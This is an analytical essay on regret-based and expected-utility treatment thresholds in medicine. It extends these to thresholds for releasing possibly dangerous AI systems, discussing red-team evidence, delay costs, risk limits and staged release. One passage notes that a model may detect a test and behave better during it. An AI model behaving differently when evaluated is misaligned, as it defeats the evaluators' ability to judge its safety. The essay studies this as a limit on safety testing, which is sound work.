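These models have had little testing. In a 2024 review, Scarffe and colleagues screened 1,618 articles published up to July 2023 and included 95, of which 68 named a theory behind their thresholds. Only six of those 68 used dual-processing theory. Three were reviews, two illustrated the theory with hypothetical cases, and the last was the 2014 study. Later papers that describe the dual-processing model as the best predictor of doctors' decisions are relying on that study's 41 participants.

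Djulbegovic wrote or co-wrote 21 of the 68 articles. He and his colleagues also ran the 2014 study and both end-of-life studies, and they helped write the liver cancer study. Other researchers might have chosen a stronger rival to the regret models or noticed the problem with γ, though this isn't evidence of bias.

The review also covers 44 articles on personal and professional influences on thresholds, such as age, specialty and experience. The findings often conflict. Age made a significant difference in five studies but not in three others. Scarffe and colleagues think this may be partly because few of these studies start from a clear theory of what a threshold is, and call for more research on which theory best explains people's medical decisions.

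The more recent studies of anaesthetists and transplant surgeons don't fill this gap, because neither compares doctors' choices with a calculated threshold. In a stronger test, researchers would ask each doctor about many patients with different probabilities of disease, to find the probability at which she starts to treat. They would measure her regret on a separate occasion, then compare how well the regret models and an expected-utility model that uses her own values predict her choices for new patients.

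## Whether regret should count

Even a model that predicted every doctor's choice would not show that the choices were good. Djulbegovic and Elqayam (2017), in *Many faces of rationality*, distinguish descriptive theories, about how people decide, from normative theories, about how they should. Between these are prescriptive theories, which give advice that people can follow, given how their minds work. The studies of doctors and patients are descriptive, so advising anyone to move a threshold because of regret takes a further argument:

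1. Regret is a real harm to the person who feels it.
2. People can foresee it.
3. A good decision takes account of foreseeable harms.
4. Someone who expects more regret from one mistake than from the other should therefore move her threshold.

### How much regret is worth

Few people would deny that regret is a harm, and expected utility theory doesn't require them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of what people should want. Someone who wants to avoid regret can count it as an outcome, alongside bleeding and death. If x is the harm of the regret that follows unnecessary treatment, and y is the harm of the regret that follows a missed disease, the threshold is:

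p = (H + x) / (B + H + x + y)

This is still an expected-utility threshold. It keeps the patient's benefit (B) and harm (H) in the formula and adds only the value of the regret itself, whereas the regret threshold replaces B and H with the doctor's ratings.

For a doctor, that is usually very little. In the worst case for heparin, suppose her distress over causing a bleed is 1% as bad as the bleed, and she would feel none over a missed clot. H then rises from 5 to 5.05, and the threshold from 22.2% to 22.4%. To justify the 95% threshold that some experts recommend, x would have to be 327.5 points. Since the drug causes a bleed in one patient in 20, her regret over each bleed would have to be as bad as about 65 deaths.

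Regret matters more when the options are otherwise close and the person choosing will live with the result. In *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment*, Selby, Aquina and Pawlik describe a woman with breast cancer who chose to have the breast removed to avoid radiotherapy. She later wished she had chosen the smaller operation with radiotherapy. Both options were reasonable, so how she expected to feel about each was a good reason to prefer one.

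### Can people foresee regret?

People usually overestimate how strongly future events will affect them, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the impact bias. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found a similar error for regret in *Looking forward to looking backward*. In one of their studies, contestants ordered household products by price in two ways and chose the order they thought was correct. They expected to feel much more regret if the rejected order was correct than if both were wrong, but contestants who lost in these two ways felt about the same amount of regret. Subway riders likewise overestimated how much more they would regret just missing a train than missing it by a wide margin.

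Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that a consolation prize had softened the contestants' regret. They repeated the game without one and got the opposite result. On a scale from 0 to 225, people who narrowly lost reported an average regret of 146, while people who only imagined narrowly losing predicted 104. In a card game afterwards, 78% of the losers declined a further gamble, compared with 33% of those who had imagined losing.

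The reversal depends heavily on the choice to exclude some participants. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 people who narrowly lost, because those 12 doubted that the games were fair or that the money was real. They reported an average regret of about 95, and including them would lower the losers' average to about 125 and halve the gap. There was a good reason to exclude them, since someone who thinks a game is rigged has less to regret.

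*Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people overestimated how much regret they would feel after a failed negotiation, but that students who got better marks than they expected had slightly underestimated theirs. The paper advises people to discount the regret they anticipate. This advice fits the negotiation finding better than the finding about marks.

Overestimating both regrets by the same factor wouldn't change a doctor's regret threshold, but these studies suggest that the error varies with the situation. The studies concern trains, small prizes and coursework, so they can't show whether doctors overestimate their regret over a patient's death. They are a reason to treat predictions of regret as rough estimates, but not to ignore them.

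### Reducing regret without changing the treatment

Even when regret is a foreseeable harm, there may be an easier way to reduce it than changing the decision. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, point out that people can regret an outcome, the choice itself or the way they made it. A doctor can't guarantee a good outcome, but she can check the patient's risk of bleeding, discuss the options with him and record her reasons. If he then bleeds, she has less to reproach herself for. Selby and colleagues similarly argue that a patient's regret doesn't prove that the patient and doctor decided badly.

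Changing treatment to avoid regret can do patients great harm. Suppose a doctor feels harm from treating twice as strongly as harm from not treating, and so withholds heparin from 1,000 patients who each have a 30% chance of a clot. On the worst-case figures, she fails to prevent about 52 deaths and avoids 35 dangerous bleeds. Relying on colleagues' support to manage her regret after a bleed would harm her patients much less. *Rational decision making in medicine* itself argues that regret is most useful when people learn from it without blaming themselves, which is a reason to manage the feeling rather than base treatment on it.

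Felt regret also depends on what people find out. A doctor who gives heparin to a patient without a clot may never learn that he didn't need it if he doesn't bleed. If she tries to minimise the regret she will feel, she has a reason to prefer mistakes that stay hidden, and even to avoid follow-up tests that might reveal them. Expected regret doesn't have this problem because it counts a mistake whether or not anyone discovers it.

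### Valuing what might have been

Some philosophers argue that it can be rational to care about missed alternatives even when this conflicts with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, begin with the Allais paradox, in which people choose between two lotteries and then between two others. Each lottery has 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
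|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| First choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Second choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery they choose, so under expected utility theory those tickets shouldn't affect the decision. The two choices are otherwise identical, so people should take the safe lottery in both or the risky one in both.

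Regret offers an explanation, because winning nothing feels worse to someone who gave up a certain £2,400 than to someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. The philosopher John Broome suggested counting such feelings as part of the outcomes. For someone who values every pound equally, the risky lottery is worth £9 more on average in both choices. If the regret of giving up a certain prize is as bad as losing more than £900, a 1% chance of it outweighs the £9 and makes the safe lottery better in the first choice. Expected utility theory can then accommodate both answers.

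Bradley and Stefánsson think that adding regret to the description of an outcome leaves too much unexplained, because it doesn't show how the regret arises from the options. They extend a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people assign a value to any statement about the world, to cover statements about what would have happened. "I won nothing, but the other lottery would have paid" can then be worse than "I won nothing, and might have won nothing either way". People who value outcomes like this can be consistent in Jeffrey's sense without maximising expected utility.

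They also argue that expected utility theory, as they formulate it, relies on assumptions that a rational person can reject. One is that what actually happens gives no information about what would have happened otherwise. But if a prize is in one of two boxes and you open the empty one, you know you would have won the prize by opening the other. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility.

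Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, reply to a later book by Bradley that uses Jeffrey's framework. They agree that expected utility isn't a universal requirement of rationality, but they don't think Jeffrey's theory is general enough for judging it, and they reject the strategy of redescribing outcomes. One of their objections matters for thresholds, which are probabilities, because the standard version of Jeffrey's theory doesn't fully separate how likely a person thinks something is from how much she values it. The philosopher James Joyce restores this separation by treating judgments of likelihood as a separate starting point, but Mongin and Baccelli point out that this abandons the usual practice of deriving probabilities from preferences alone.

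Critics often complain that redescription can make any behaviour consistent with expected utility theory. Schwarz defends the practice but accepts this, since one can always imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in that way. The complaint isn't very damaging for treatment thresholds, because a doctor who defends a 95% threshold by adding regret to the outcomes has to put a value on that regret. Anyone can then ask whether a bleed she regrets causing is really as bad as 65 deaths.

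Bradley and Stefánsson's case is strongest when people choose for themselves. They show that caring about missed alternatives need not be irrational, but they leave it to psychology to explain why people care. Their argument doesn't imply that someone without such preferences should acquire them, or that a doctor may satisfy hers when that is worse for the patient.

### Does expected utility lead to overtreatment?

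Another argument for regret is that applying expected utility theory strictly would have bad results in practice. Hozo and Djulbegovic raised this possibility for diagnostic tests in their 2009 reply to DeKay, and *Rational decision making in medicine* extends it to treatment. Regulators approve drugs only if the benefits outweigh the harms, and doctors see most tests as harmless, so the calculated thresholds are low. For tuberculosis, the paper puts the benefit of treatment at 36 times the harm, which gives a threshold of 2.7%. Most patients treated at that probability don't have the disease. The paper concludes that overtreatment and overtesting are "built into" the theory, and says that accounting for regret raises the tuberculosis threshold to between 20% and 60%.

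But a precaution can be worthwhile even if most people turn out not to need it, as with seat belts. If 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of tuberculosis, treating them all gives about 950 people drugs they don't need. If each unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 950 units, compared with a benefit of 50 × 36, or 1,800 units. Anyone who still thinks this is overtreatment probably doubts the figure of 36. A threshold of 20% implies a benefit-to-harm ratio of 4, so the harm would have to be nine times the estimate to justify that threshold.

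The estimate could well be too low, because it might leave out the cost of the drugs, the burden of taking them for months, or the delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. Expected utility theory can include all of these. In a study of hospital inpatients by Mittman and colleagues, counting monetary costs more than tripled the threshold for preventive anticoagulants, without appealing to regret.

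Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee a very low threshold either. A drug whose benefit is 1.5 times its harm has a threshold of 40%. The belief that tests are harmless is often factually wrong. If the clot test discussed earlier did the patient half a point of harm, the probability at which it is worth ordering would rise from about 6% to 9%.

Doctors may also overtreat because they estimate probabilities poorly. A doctor who thinks a 2% risk is 10% will overtreat even with a perfect threshold. *Rational decision making in medicine* attributes undertreatment to such errors, but doesn't consider that they could equally explain overtreatment.

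Taking regret into account also doesn't reliably prevent unnecessary care. As the paper acknowledges, doctors who most regret missing a disease will have lower treatment thresholds and treat more people unnecessarily. Rules based on acceptable regret can also permit unnecessary testing.

Djulbegovic and Elqayam recommend expected utility for health policy but argue that insisting on it can be "pragmatically irrational" because it ignores individual circumstances. Their example is a guideline that ends bowel cancer screening at 75, although a very fit older patient might still benefit. But that patient has more to gain from screening than the average person of the same age, so B is larger and the expected-utility threshold is lower. The theory can be applied using the patient's own probability, benefit and harm, and using averages for everyone is only a shortcut.

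### Causing harm and allowing it

Harm from acting can be given more weight for a moral reason separate from regret. Many philosophers hold that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. A doctor who thinks it is twice as hard to justify has a threshold of 36.4% for heparin, the same as the doctor who feels harm from acting twice as strongly.

Regret and the duty not to cause harm can still lead to different decisions. The duty applies equally to a doctor who never feels regret, and support from colleagues doesn't weaken it. Regret can also favour treatment, as it did for the parents who vaccinated to avoid it, while the duty can only count against causing harm. If a colleague started heparin overnight, letting it run may feel like an omission, but the hospital's drug would still cause any bleeding.

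Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, argue that such a duty is coherent. They let the value of a decision depend on what would have happened under the alternatives, so that a death caused by a new drug can count for more than a death the drug would have prevented. They prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when defined over both actual and alternative outcomes, but may be intransitive when defined over actual outcomes alone. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he still doesn't see the appeal of such utilities and has never thought regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory.

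Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected that this kind of rule can select the more dangerous of two options. In their example, someone must play Russian roulette with either a 1-in-6 or a 1-in-7 chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the 1-in-7 gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the 1-in-6 gun, the rule can select the 1-in-6 gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights make sense elsewhere. Suppose a judge can release arrested people or demand cash bail. Out of every 42 people, 35 avoid another arrest if released and 36 do if the judge demands bail. If each person's two possible outcomes are independent, bail prevents six arrests and causes five. A judge who thinks that harm the state causes is twice as bad as harm it fails to prevent would release them.

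However, that answer depends on something the judge can't observe. The same totals would arise if bail prevented one arrest and caused none, in which case she should demand it. Comparing arrest rates can't distinguish these cases, because nobody is both released and held to bail. Critics of these utilities have raised this problem, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary data are enough only for utilities with a special additive form. Utilities that put extra weight on harm from acting don't have that form.

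The duty is also weaker when the same person faces both risks and can agree to them. A patient with a 30% chance of a clot faces less expected harm with heparin than without it. If he doesn't mind whether a clot or a drug harms him, it is hard to see why his doctor should. If he does mind, his own preference raises H. The duty is stronger when a patient can't consent, and strongest when helping some people means harming others, as when a vaccine would kill some children who would otherwise have lived.

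### Deciding for someone else

When a doctor changes a treatment to protect herself from regret, her patient bears the consequences. In *Avoidance of Anticipated Regret*, Sorum, Mullet and colleagues (2004) studied regret among 65 American and French doctors who considered ordering prostate-specific antigen tests for hypothetical men. If a doctor orders the test mainly because she dreads missing a cancer, the man risks an unnecessary biopsy. Relatives can have the same conflict. *The Psychology of Patient Decision Making* describes how they may press for aggressive care because they would feel horrible if they hadn't given the patient every chance to survive.

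The case for counting the patient's own regret is stronger, but that regret is also an incomplete guide. If he refuses heparin and dies of a clot, he can't regret refusing it, whereas if he takes it and survives a bleed, he may regret that for years. Counting only the regret he would live to feel would make him more careful about mistakes he would survive than about fatal ones.

A doctor's regret can still be useful evidence. Suppose she accepts the worst-case figures for heparin but feels she would regret giving it to a patient with a 30% chance of a clot. Withholding the drug at that probability makes sense only if H is at least 7.5 points rather than 5. So she can ask whether this patient's risk of a dangerous bleed might be 7.5%, or whether he would find a bleed unusually hard to live with. If he has bled before, her reluctance may reflect something that the average figures omit, and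 she should raise H. If the only reason she can find is the memory of her last patient, she should give him the drug.

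## Thresholds for releasing an AI system that may be dangerous

A developer who must decide whether to release a new AI system has a problem like the doctor's. Danger takes the place of disease, and withholding the system takes the place of treatment. Let q be the probability that the system is dangerous, C the loss from releasing a dangerous system and M the loss from withholding a beneficial one. Releasing has an expected regret of q·C and withholding has one of (1 − q)·M, so the developer is indifferent when:

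q·C = (1 − q)·M

q* = M / (M + C)

This is the danger threshold, q*. It is the expected-utility threshold with C in place of B and M in place of H. The developer should withhold the system if q is above q* and release it if q is below q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1,000 and M is 10. These values show how the models behave when one mistake is much worse than the other. The danger threshold is 10 / 1,010, or 0.99%. Out of 1,010 systems at this threshold, 10 would be dangerous. Releasing them all would cause a loss of 10 × 1,000, the same as the loss of 1,000 × 10 from withholding them all.

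### One example under every rule

For heparin in the worst case, one mistake was 3.5 times as bad as the other. Here the ratio is 100, so the rules disagree much more:

| Rule | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility or expected regret | None beyond C and M | Withhold above 0.99% |
| Felt regret | Ratings of 100 for a dangerous release and 10 for a needless restriction | Withhold above 9.1% |
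| Regret theory | Only regret matters, and it grows with the cube of the loss | Withhold above 0.0001% |
| Minimax regret | None beyond C and M | Withhold at any q above zero |
| Acceptable regret | R0 = 1 | Release tolerable up to 0.1%, withholding from 90% |
| Dual-processing | γ = 0.5, felt losses of 20 for release and 10 for withholding | Withhold above 0.5% |
| Dual-processing | γ = 0.5, felt losses of 20 for release and 30 for withholding | Withhold above 1.5% |

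The rating scale raises the threshold because it stops at 100. A developer who rates a needless restriction at 10 can rate a dangerous release at most ten times as high, although the loss is 100 times as large. If C were 1,000 times M, no pair of whole-number ratings above zero could express the ratio. Ratings of 10 and 100 give a threshold of 9.1%, so a system with a 5% chance of danger would be released, even though releasing it has an expected loss of 50, compared with 9.5 for withholding it.

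The ratings could also match the developer's actual regret. If regret grows with the square root of the loss, a loss 100 times as large causes ten times the regret, and the threshold is again 9.1%. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the scale's maximum was too low or the developer's regret grows more slowly than the loss.

Regret that grows faster than the loss has the opposite effect. With cubic regret, the threshold for someone who cares only about regret is one in a million. Someone who also cares about the losses themselves has a threshold between one in a million and 0.99%. For example, if C is scaled to 1 and the weight on regret is 3, the threshold is 0.14%.

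Minimax regret favours withholding any system that could be dangerous, because the largest regret is 1,000 from releasing and 10 from withholding. Even at a one-in-a-billion chance of danger, the developer gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of a millionth. Releasing the system at random with a probability of 0.99% only lowers the maximum expected regret from 10 to 9.9.

Statisticians have a less extreme version for decisions based on sample data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a planner who counts regret from wrongly adopting an innovation K times as heavily as regret from wrongly rejecting it. In a standard model with normally distributed data, the usual 5% significance test corresponds to a K of about 102, and a 1% test to about 970. So a planner with this example's ratio of 100 would release a system on roughly the evidence that a 5% test requires,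 instead of never releasing it.

Under acceptable regret with a limit of 1, the developer has no tolerable option when the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 90%, a range that probably includes most disputed systems. At a 2% chance, releasing has an expected regret of 20 and withholding 9.8. Both exceed the limit, though withholding is clearly better. With a limit of 10, withholding is tolerable at any chance of danger, because its expected regret never exceeds 10. With a limit of 50, release is tolerable up to a 5% chance, about five times the danger threshold.

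The dual-processing thresholds are moderate only because felt losses are so much smaller than actual ones. A loss of 1,000 feels like 20. People may be this insensitive to scale, as the experiments behind Mukherjee's model suggest. But if felt losses matched actual ones, the threshold would fall to zero at a γ of only about 0.02, and at any higher γ the developer would withhold every system that might be dangerous.

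As with heparin, the two regret-based models can move the threshold in opposite directions. Ratings of 100 and 10 raise it to 9.1% in the simple regret model but lower it to −3.5% in the dual-processing model with γ = 0.5. If a system had a 5% chance of being dangerous, a developer with those ratings would release it under the simple regret model but withhold it under the dual-processing model.

### Release or restriction as the action

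The formulas give the same answer if release is treated as the action. The condition is then safety, which has probability 1 − q, and the developer should release the system when that probability is above C / (M + C), or 99.01%. This is the same as releasing it when q is below 0.99%. For felt losses of 20 and 10, the dual-processing formula requires a 99.5% chance of safety, which matches the 0.5% in the table.

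The label can still change how strongly someone feels each regret, as it did for starting and stopping heparin. Suppose a developer regrets harm twice as much when it results from acting. Before a release, she doubles C, and her threshold is 10 / 2,010, or 0.5%. Once the system is public, withdrawing it is the action, so she doubles M instead, and her threshold is 20 / 1,020, or 2%. She would refuse to release a system with a 1.5% chance of being dangerous but would leave it available if it were already public.

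A regulator who has to step in to block a release is in the same position as a developer considering a withdrawal. With the same estimates and feelings about action, the regulator would have a threshold of 2%, while a developer deciding whether to release would have a threshold of 0.5%. After an accident the effect might reverse, as it did for the football coaches, because people may then regret inaction more than action.

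### Estimating the chance of danger

A threshold near 1% is useful only if the developer can tell a 0.5% chance of danger from a 5% one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much red-teaming (trying to make a model produce harmful output) this takes. Kaur's rule is to deploy a model when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. If the loss from an unsafe release is 100 times as large, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, a probability of 0.99%, as in the example.

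A developer who starts with even odds therefore needs evidence that lowers them by a factor of 100. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often, and asks how many test prompts in a row must produce no harm:

| Harmful answers from an unsafe model | Clean prompts required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

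The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones, including the catastrophes that would justify a high C. The number of prompts needed also depends on the decision rule. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the felt-regret threshold of 9.1% requires 458 clean prompts, while the threshold for cubic regret requires about 2,740.

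Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts. Suppose an expert team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent failures by such teams are enough to lower the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, each failure is weaker evidence, and 12 are needed.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, so 1,000 of them may provide much less information than 1,000 independent trials. The evidence is weaker still if the model detects a test and behaves better during it. So for rare harms, a developer's q after testing may be close to her starting estimate.

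### What a delay costs

Recent models of AI release mostly weigh the danger against the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it and 1,400 if the launch succeeds, because everyone's risk of death would then stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. A failed launch would kill everyone. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 97%.

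This is the danger threshold with different inputs. A failed launch means losing 40 years of life, so C is 40. Never launching means forgoing the other 1,360 years, so M is 1,360 and q* is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would be 20 / 60, or 33%.

Few people propose never launching, so the more useful comparison is with a delay. Using Bostrom's figures, a one-year delay costs an average of about 34 years of life, because one person in 40 dies during the year and misses the 1,400. What the delay gains depends on how often it would turn a dangerous system into a safe one:

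| Chance that a year's delay makes a dangerous system safe | Danger threshold for delaying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 10% | about 20% |

The assumptions that justify releasing a system at a 97% risk, if the alternative is never releasing it, can also justify waiting a year when the risk is 5%. The disagreement is then mainly about how much safer the extra year would make the system.

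Bostrom's fuller models have the same structure. Delays are short when safety work progresses very quickly, because the risk soon falls, and when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when progress falls between these extremes. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study it directly, so he often recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it.

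In one version, the developer also runs safety tests. The developer initially treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and repeats the test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a few tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't distinguish between these two. Under the best policy, the developer launches early after passes and waits after failures, which isn't possible with a fixed launch date.

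The main objection is that Bostrom counts only losses to people alive today. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but set this aside to keep the paper from growing longer. If extinction also meant the loss of 136,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and future people lost nothing if AI were never launched, the threshold q* would fall from 97% to about 1%. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

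An earlier forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. They could die before the benefits arrive if there is a long delay, while humanity as a whole can wait.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that may race to superintelligence or agree to pause. A mutual pause is stable if the harm to each state from losing control of superintelligence exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the winner of the race would gain less. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause rational in more cases.

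### Limits on monthly risk

Another approach is to set the acceptable danger directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors hold each leading company to a limit such as a 1% existential risk per month. If a month's pause would remove that month's risk entirely, the danger-threshold formula makes a 1% limit right for someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as losing a month of progress, or about as bad as losing eight years of it. Most people would probably consider extinction much worse than that. However, a pause may only postpone the risk, which would make the pause less valuable and a higher limit easier to defend.

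In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both such a limit and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, a deadline meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed for 18 months. The most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would therefore have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it.

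Both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. One way to keep both is to use the spare computing power for safety research, which works only if productivity is somewhat higher than this minimum. At the lowest productivity where this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

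Gan doesn't convert risk and services into a common unit, so he derives no danger threshold. But his figures imply that cutting the risk by 67 percentage points is worth losing 13% of the services if a catastrophe is at least as bad as losing about a fifth of the services. Anyone who accepts the scenario should find that an easy choice, so the dispute is about whether to accept the scenario.

### Minimax regret for pacing AI

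No published work seems to apply Djulbegovic and Hozo's regret, acceptable-regret or dual-processing models to AI. The closest work uses minimax regret to study how fast to develop AI, rather than whether to release a particular system. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator who must divide a company's computing power between capabilities research, safety research and services for customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

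The regulator doesn't know how safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capabilities, and whether the danger continues after the period ends. For each possibility, a rule's regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under that rule than under the best feasible one.

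If customers may lose at most 11.5% of their services, and can use all the freed computing power once development is complete, the minimax-regret rule raises the safety share to 14.5%. The increase comes from customers, and capability research stays at 50%. In the baseline case, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If customers can't use the freed computing power, the rule also cuts capability research to 41%.

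The largest regret in the first case is 5.9 percentage points, and it arises only if safety research also speeds up capabilities. Learning in advance whether it does would reduce that regret to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all. A regulator who can investigate only one of these questions should therefore investigate the effect on capabilities.

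In the earlier example, minimax regret ruled out every system that might be dangerous. It doesn't halt development here because Gan measures regret only in the probability of catastrophe, with limits set beforehand on the cost to customers and the length of delays. The regulator still trades off C against M when choosing those limits.

A rule can also have small regret and still be unsafe. If the danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is about zero because no feasible rule does noticeably better. As with the British electricity projects, the answer depends on which possibilities are included.

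### Staged release

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two ways to release a model gradually, which give developers options between full release and none. A developer can host the model on its own servers for trusted partners or the public before publishing the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Or it can start with a small group of users and expand. If a problem appears, fewer people have been exposed and the developer can still update or withdraw the system.

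A trial adds a third row to the table of regrets. Suppose it always reveals a dangerous system, which the developer then withdraws after a loss of 50, and delays a safe one at a cost of 1:

| | System dangerous | System safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release fully | 1,000 | 0 |
| Run a trial first | 50 | 1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 10 |

Two thresholds now replace the single one of 0.99%, as they did when doctors could order a test. The developer should release the system fully if q is below about 0.1%, run a trial if q is between 0.1% and 15%, and withhold the system if q is higher. If the trial misses one dangerous system in five, the range for a trial shrinks to between 0.13% and 3.6%. If the trial could cause the full loss of 1,000, it would always be worse than an immediate release, and the developer would again choose only between full release and withholding.

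The trial doesn't rescue every rule. Minimax regret still favours withholding, because the largest regret from a trial is 50. With a limit of 1, acceptable regret permits a trial only if the system is certainly safe. With cubic regret alone, the developer would prefer withholding to a trial once q exceeds 0.6%. (Three options can lead to circular preferences under regret theory, but these numbers don't.)

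Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar policy for regulators. A regulator first permits release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, then uses the results to permit wider release or order a withdrawal. They find trials valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse the release. They give Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

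Making developers pay for harm may not be enough when they and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer thinks q is 0.05% and the regulator thinks it is 5%. Even if the developer must pay the full 1,000 for any disaster, she expects a release to cost 0.5 and a trial to cost about 1, so she releases the system. The regulator expects the release to cost 50 and the trial about 3.5. A tax could correct this only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also favours limits on quantity when developers know more than regulators, and finds that the limits should adapt as the regulator learns.

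In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, however, the harm to society is proportional to the number of users. This assumption suits harms such as misinformation better than harms from a system that one user could turn into a weapon. Even a small trial of such a system might carry a substantial risk.

Some systems are both beneficial and dangerous, so q alone can't describe them. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat the release of such a model as a game in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Neither side gains a lead if the model is released to everyone or withheld. Giving it to defenders first puts them ahead, and this was the best policy throughout the range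 of capabilities they considered. The capability estimates are rough, since they came from a panel of language models.

A head start for defenders works only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute for the withheld system. Commey (2026) calculates the chance of this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. If defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Under Commey's baseline assumptions of about five months for defenders and a year for attackers, the paper's preferred head start of 1.7 years succeeds about 72% of the time.

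Commey compares four policies: restricting the model permanently, giving it to defenders first, releasing open weights with safeguards, and releasing open weights with minimal restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, defenders first was slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights were best in 44%, defenders first in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for permanent restriction to 32%, and narrowing them reduced it to 8%.

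His argument also affects the values of C and M. Withholding a system prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't cause with a substitute. At his baseline rates, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding one within a year. If all the harm came from them and only that year mattered, C would fall from 1,000 to 387 and the danger threshold would rise to 2.5%. But beneficial users also have a 50% chance of finding a substitute within the year, which would lower M from 10 to 5 and the threshold to 1.3%. If both groups found substitutes equally fast, C and M would shrink by the same proportion and the threshold would stay at 0.99%.

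## Who bears the regret when an AI system is released or withheld

The danger threshold includes C and M in full, whoever suffers them. The people who decide usually bear only part of each loss, and the harm from releasing a model is much easier to see than the benefit lost by withholding one. If criminals use a released model to shut down a hospital's computers, investigators may trace the attack to the model and its developer. If a developer withholds a model that would have helped researchers find a cure, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that releasing it could have saved them.

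Let m be the share of the lost benefit that counts for the decision-maker, whether through blame, lost income or concern for others, and let c be the share of the harm that counts. The decision-maker's threshold is then:

q = mM / (mM + cC)

If m and c are equal, this is the danger threshold again. The table keeps the earlier values of 1,000 for C and 10 for M, and the shares are only illustrative:

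| Decision-maker | Share of lost benefit counted (m) | Share of harm counted (c) | Withhold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every loss | 100% | 100% | 0.99% |
| Regulator who hears little about lost benefits | 5% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Company that pays for little of the harm | 20% | 1% | 16.7% |

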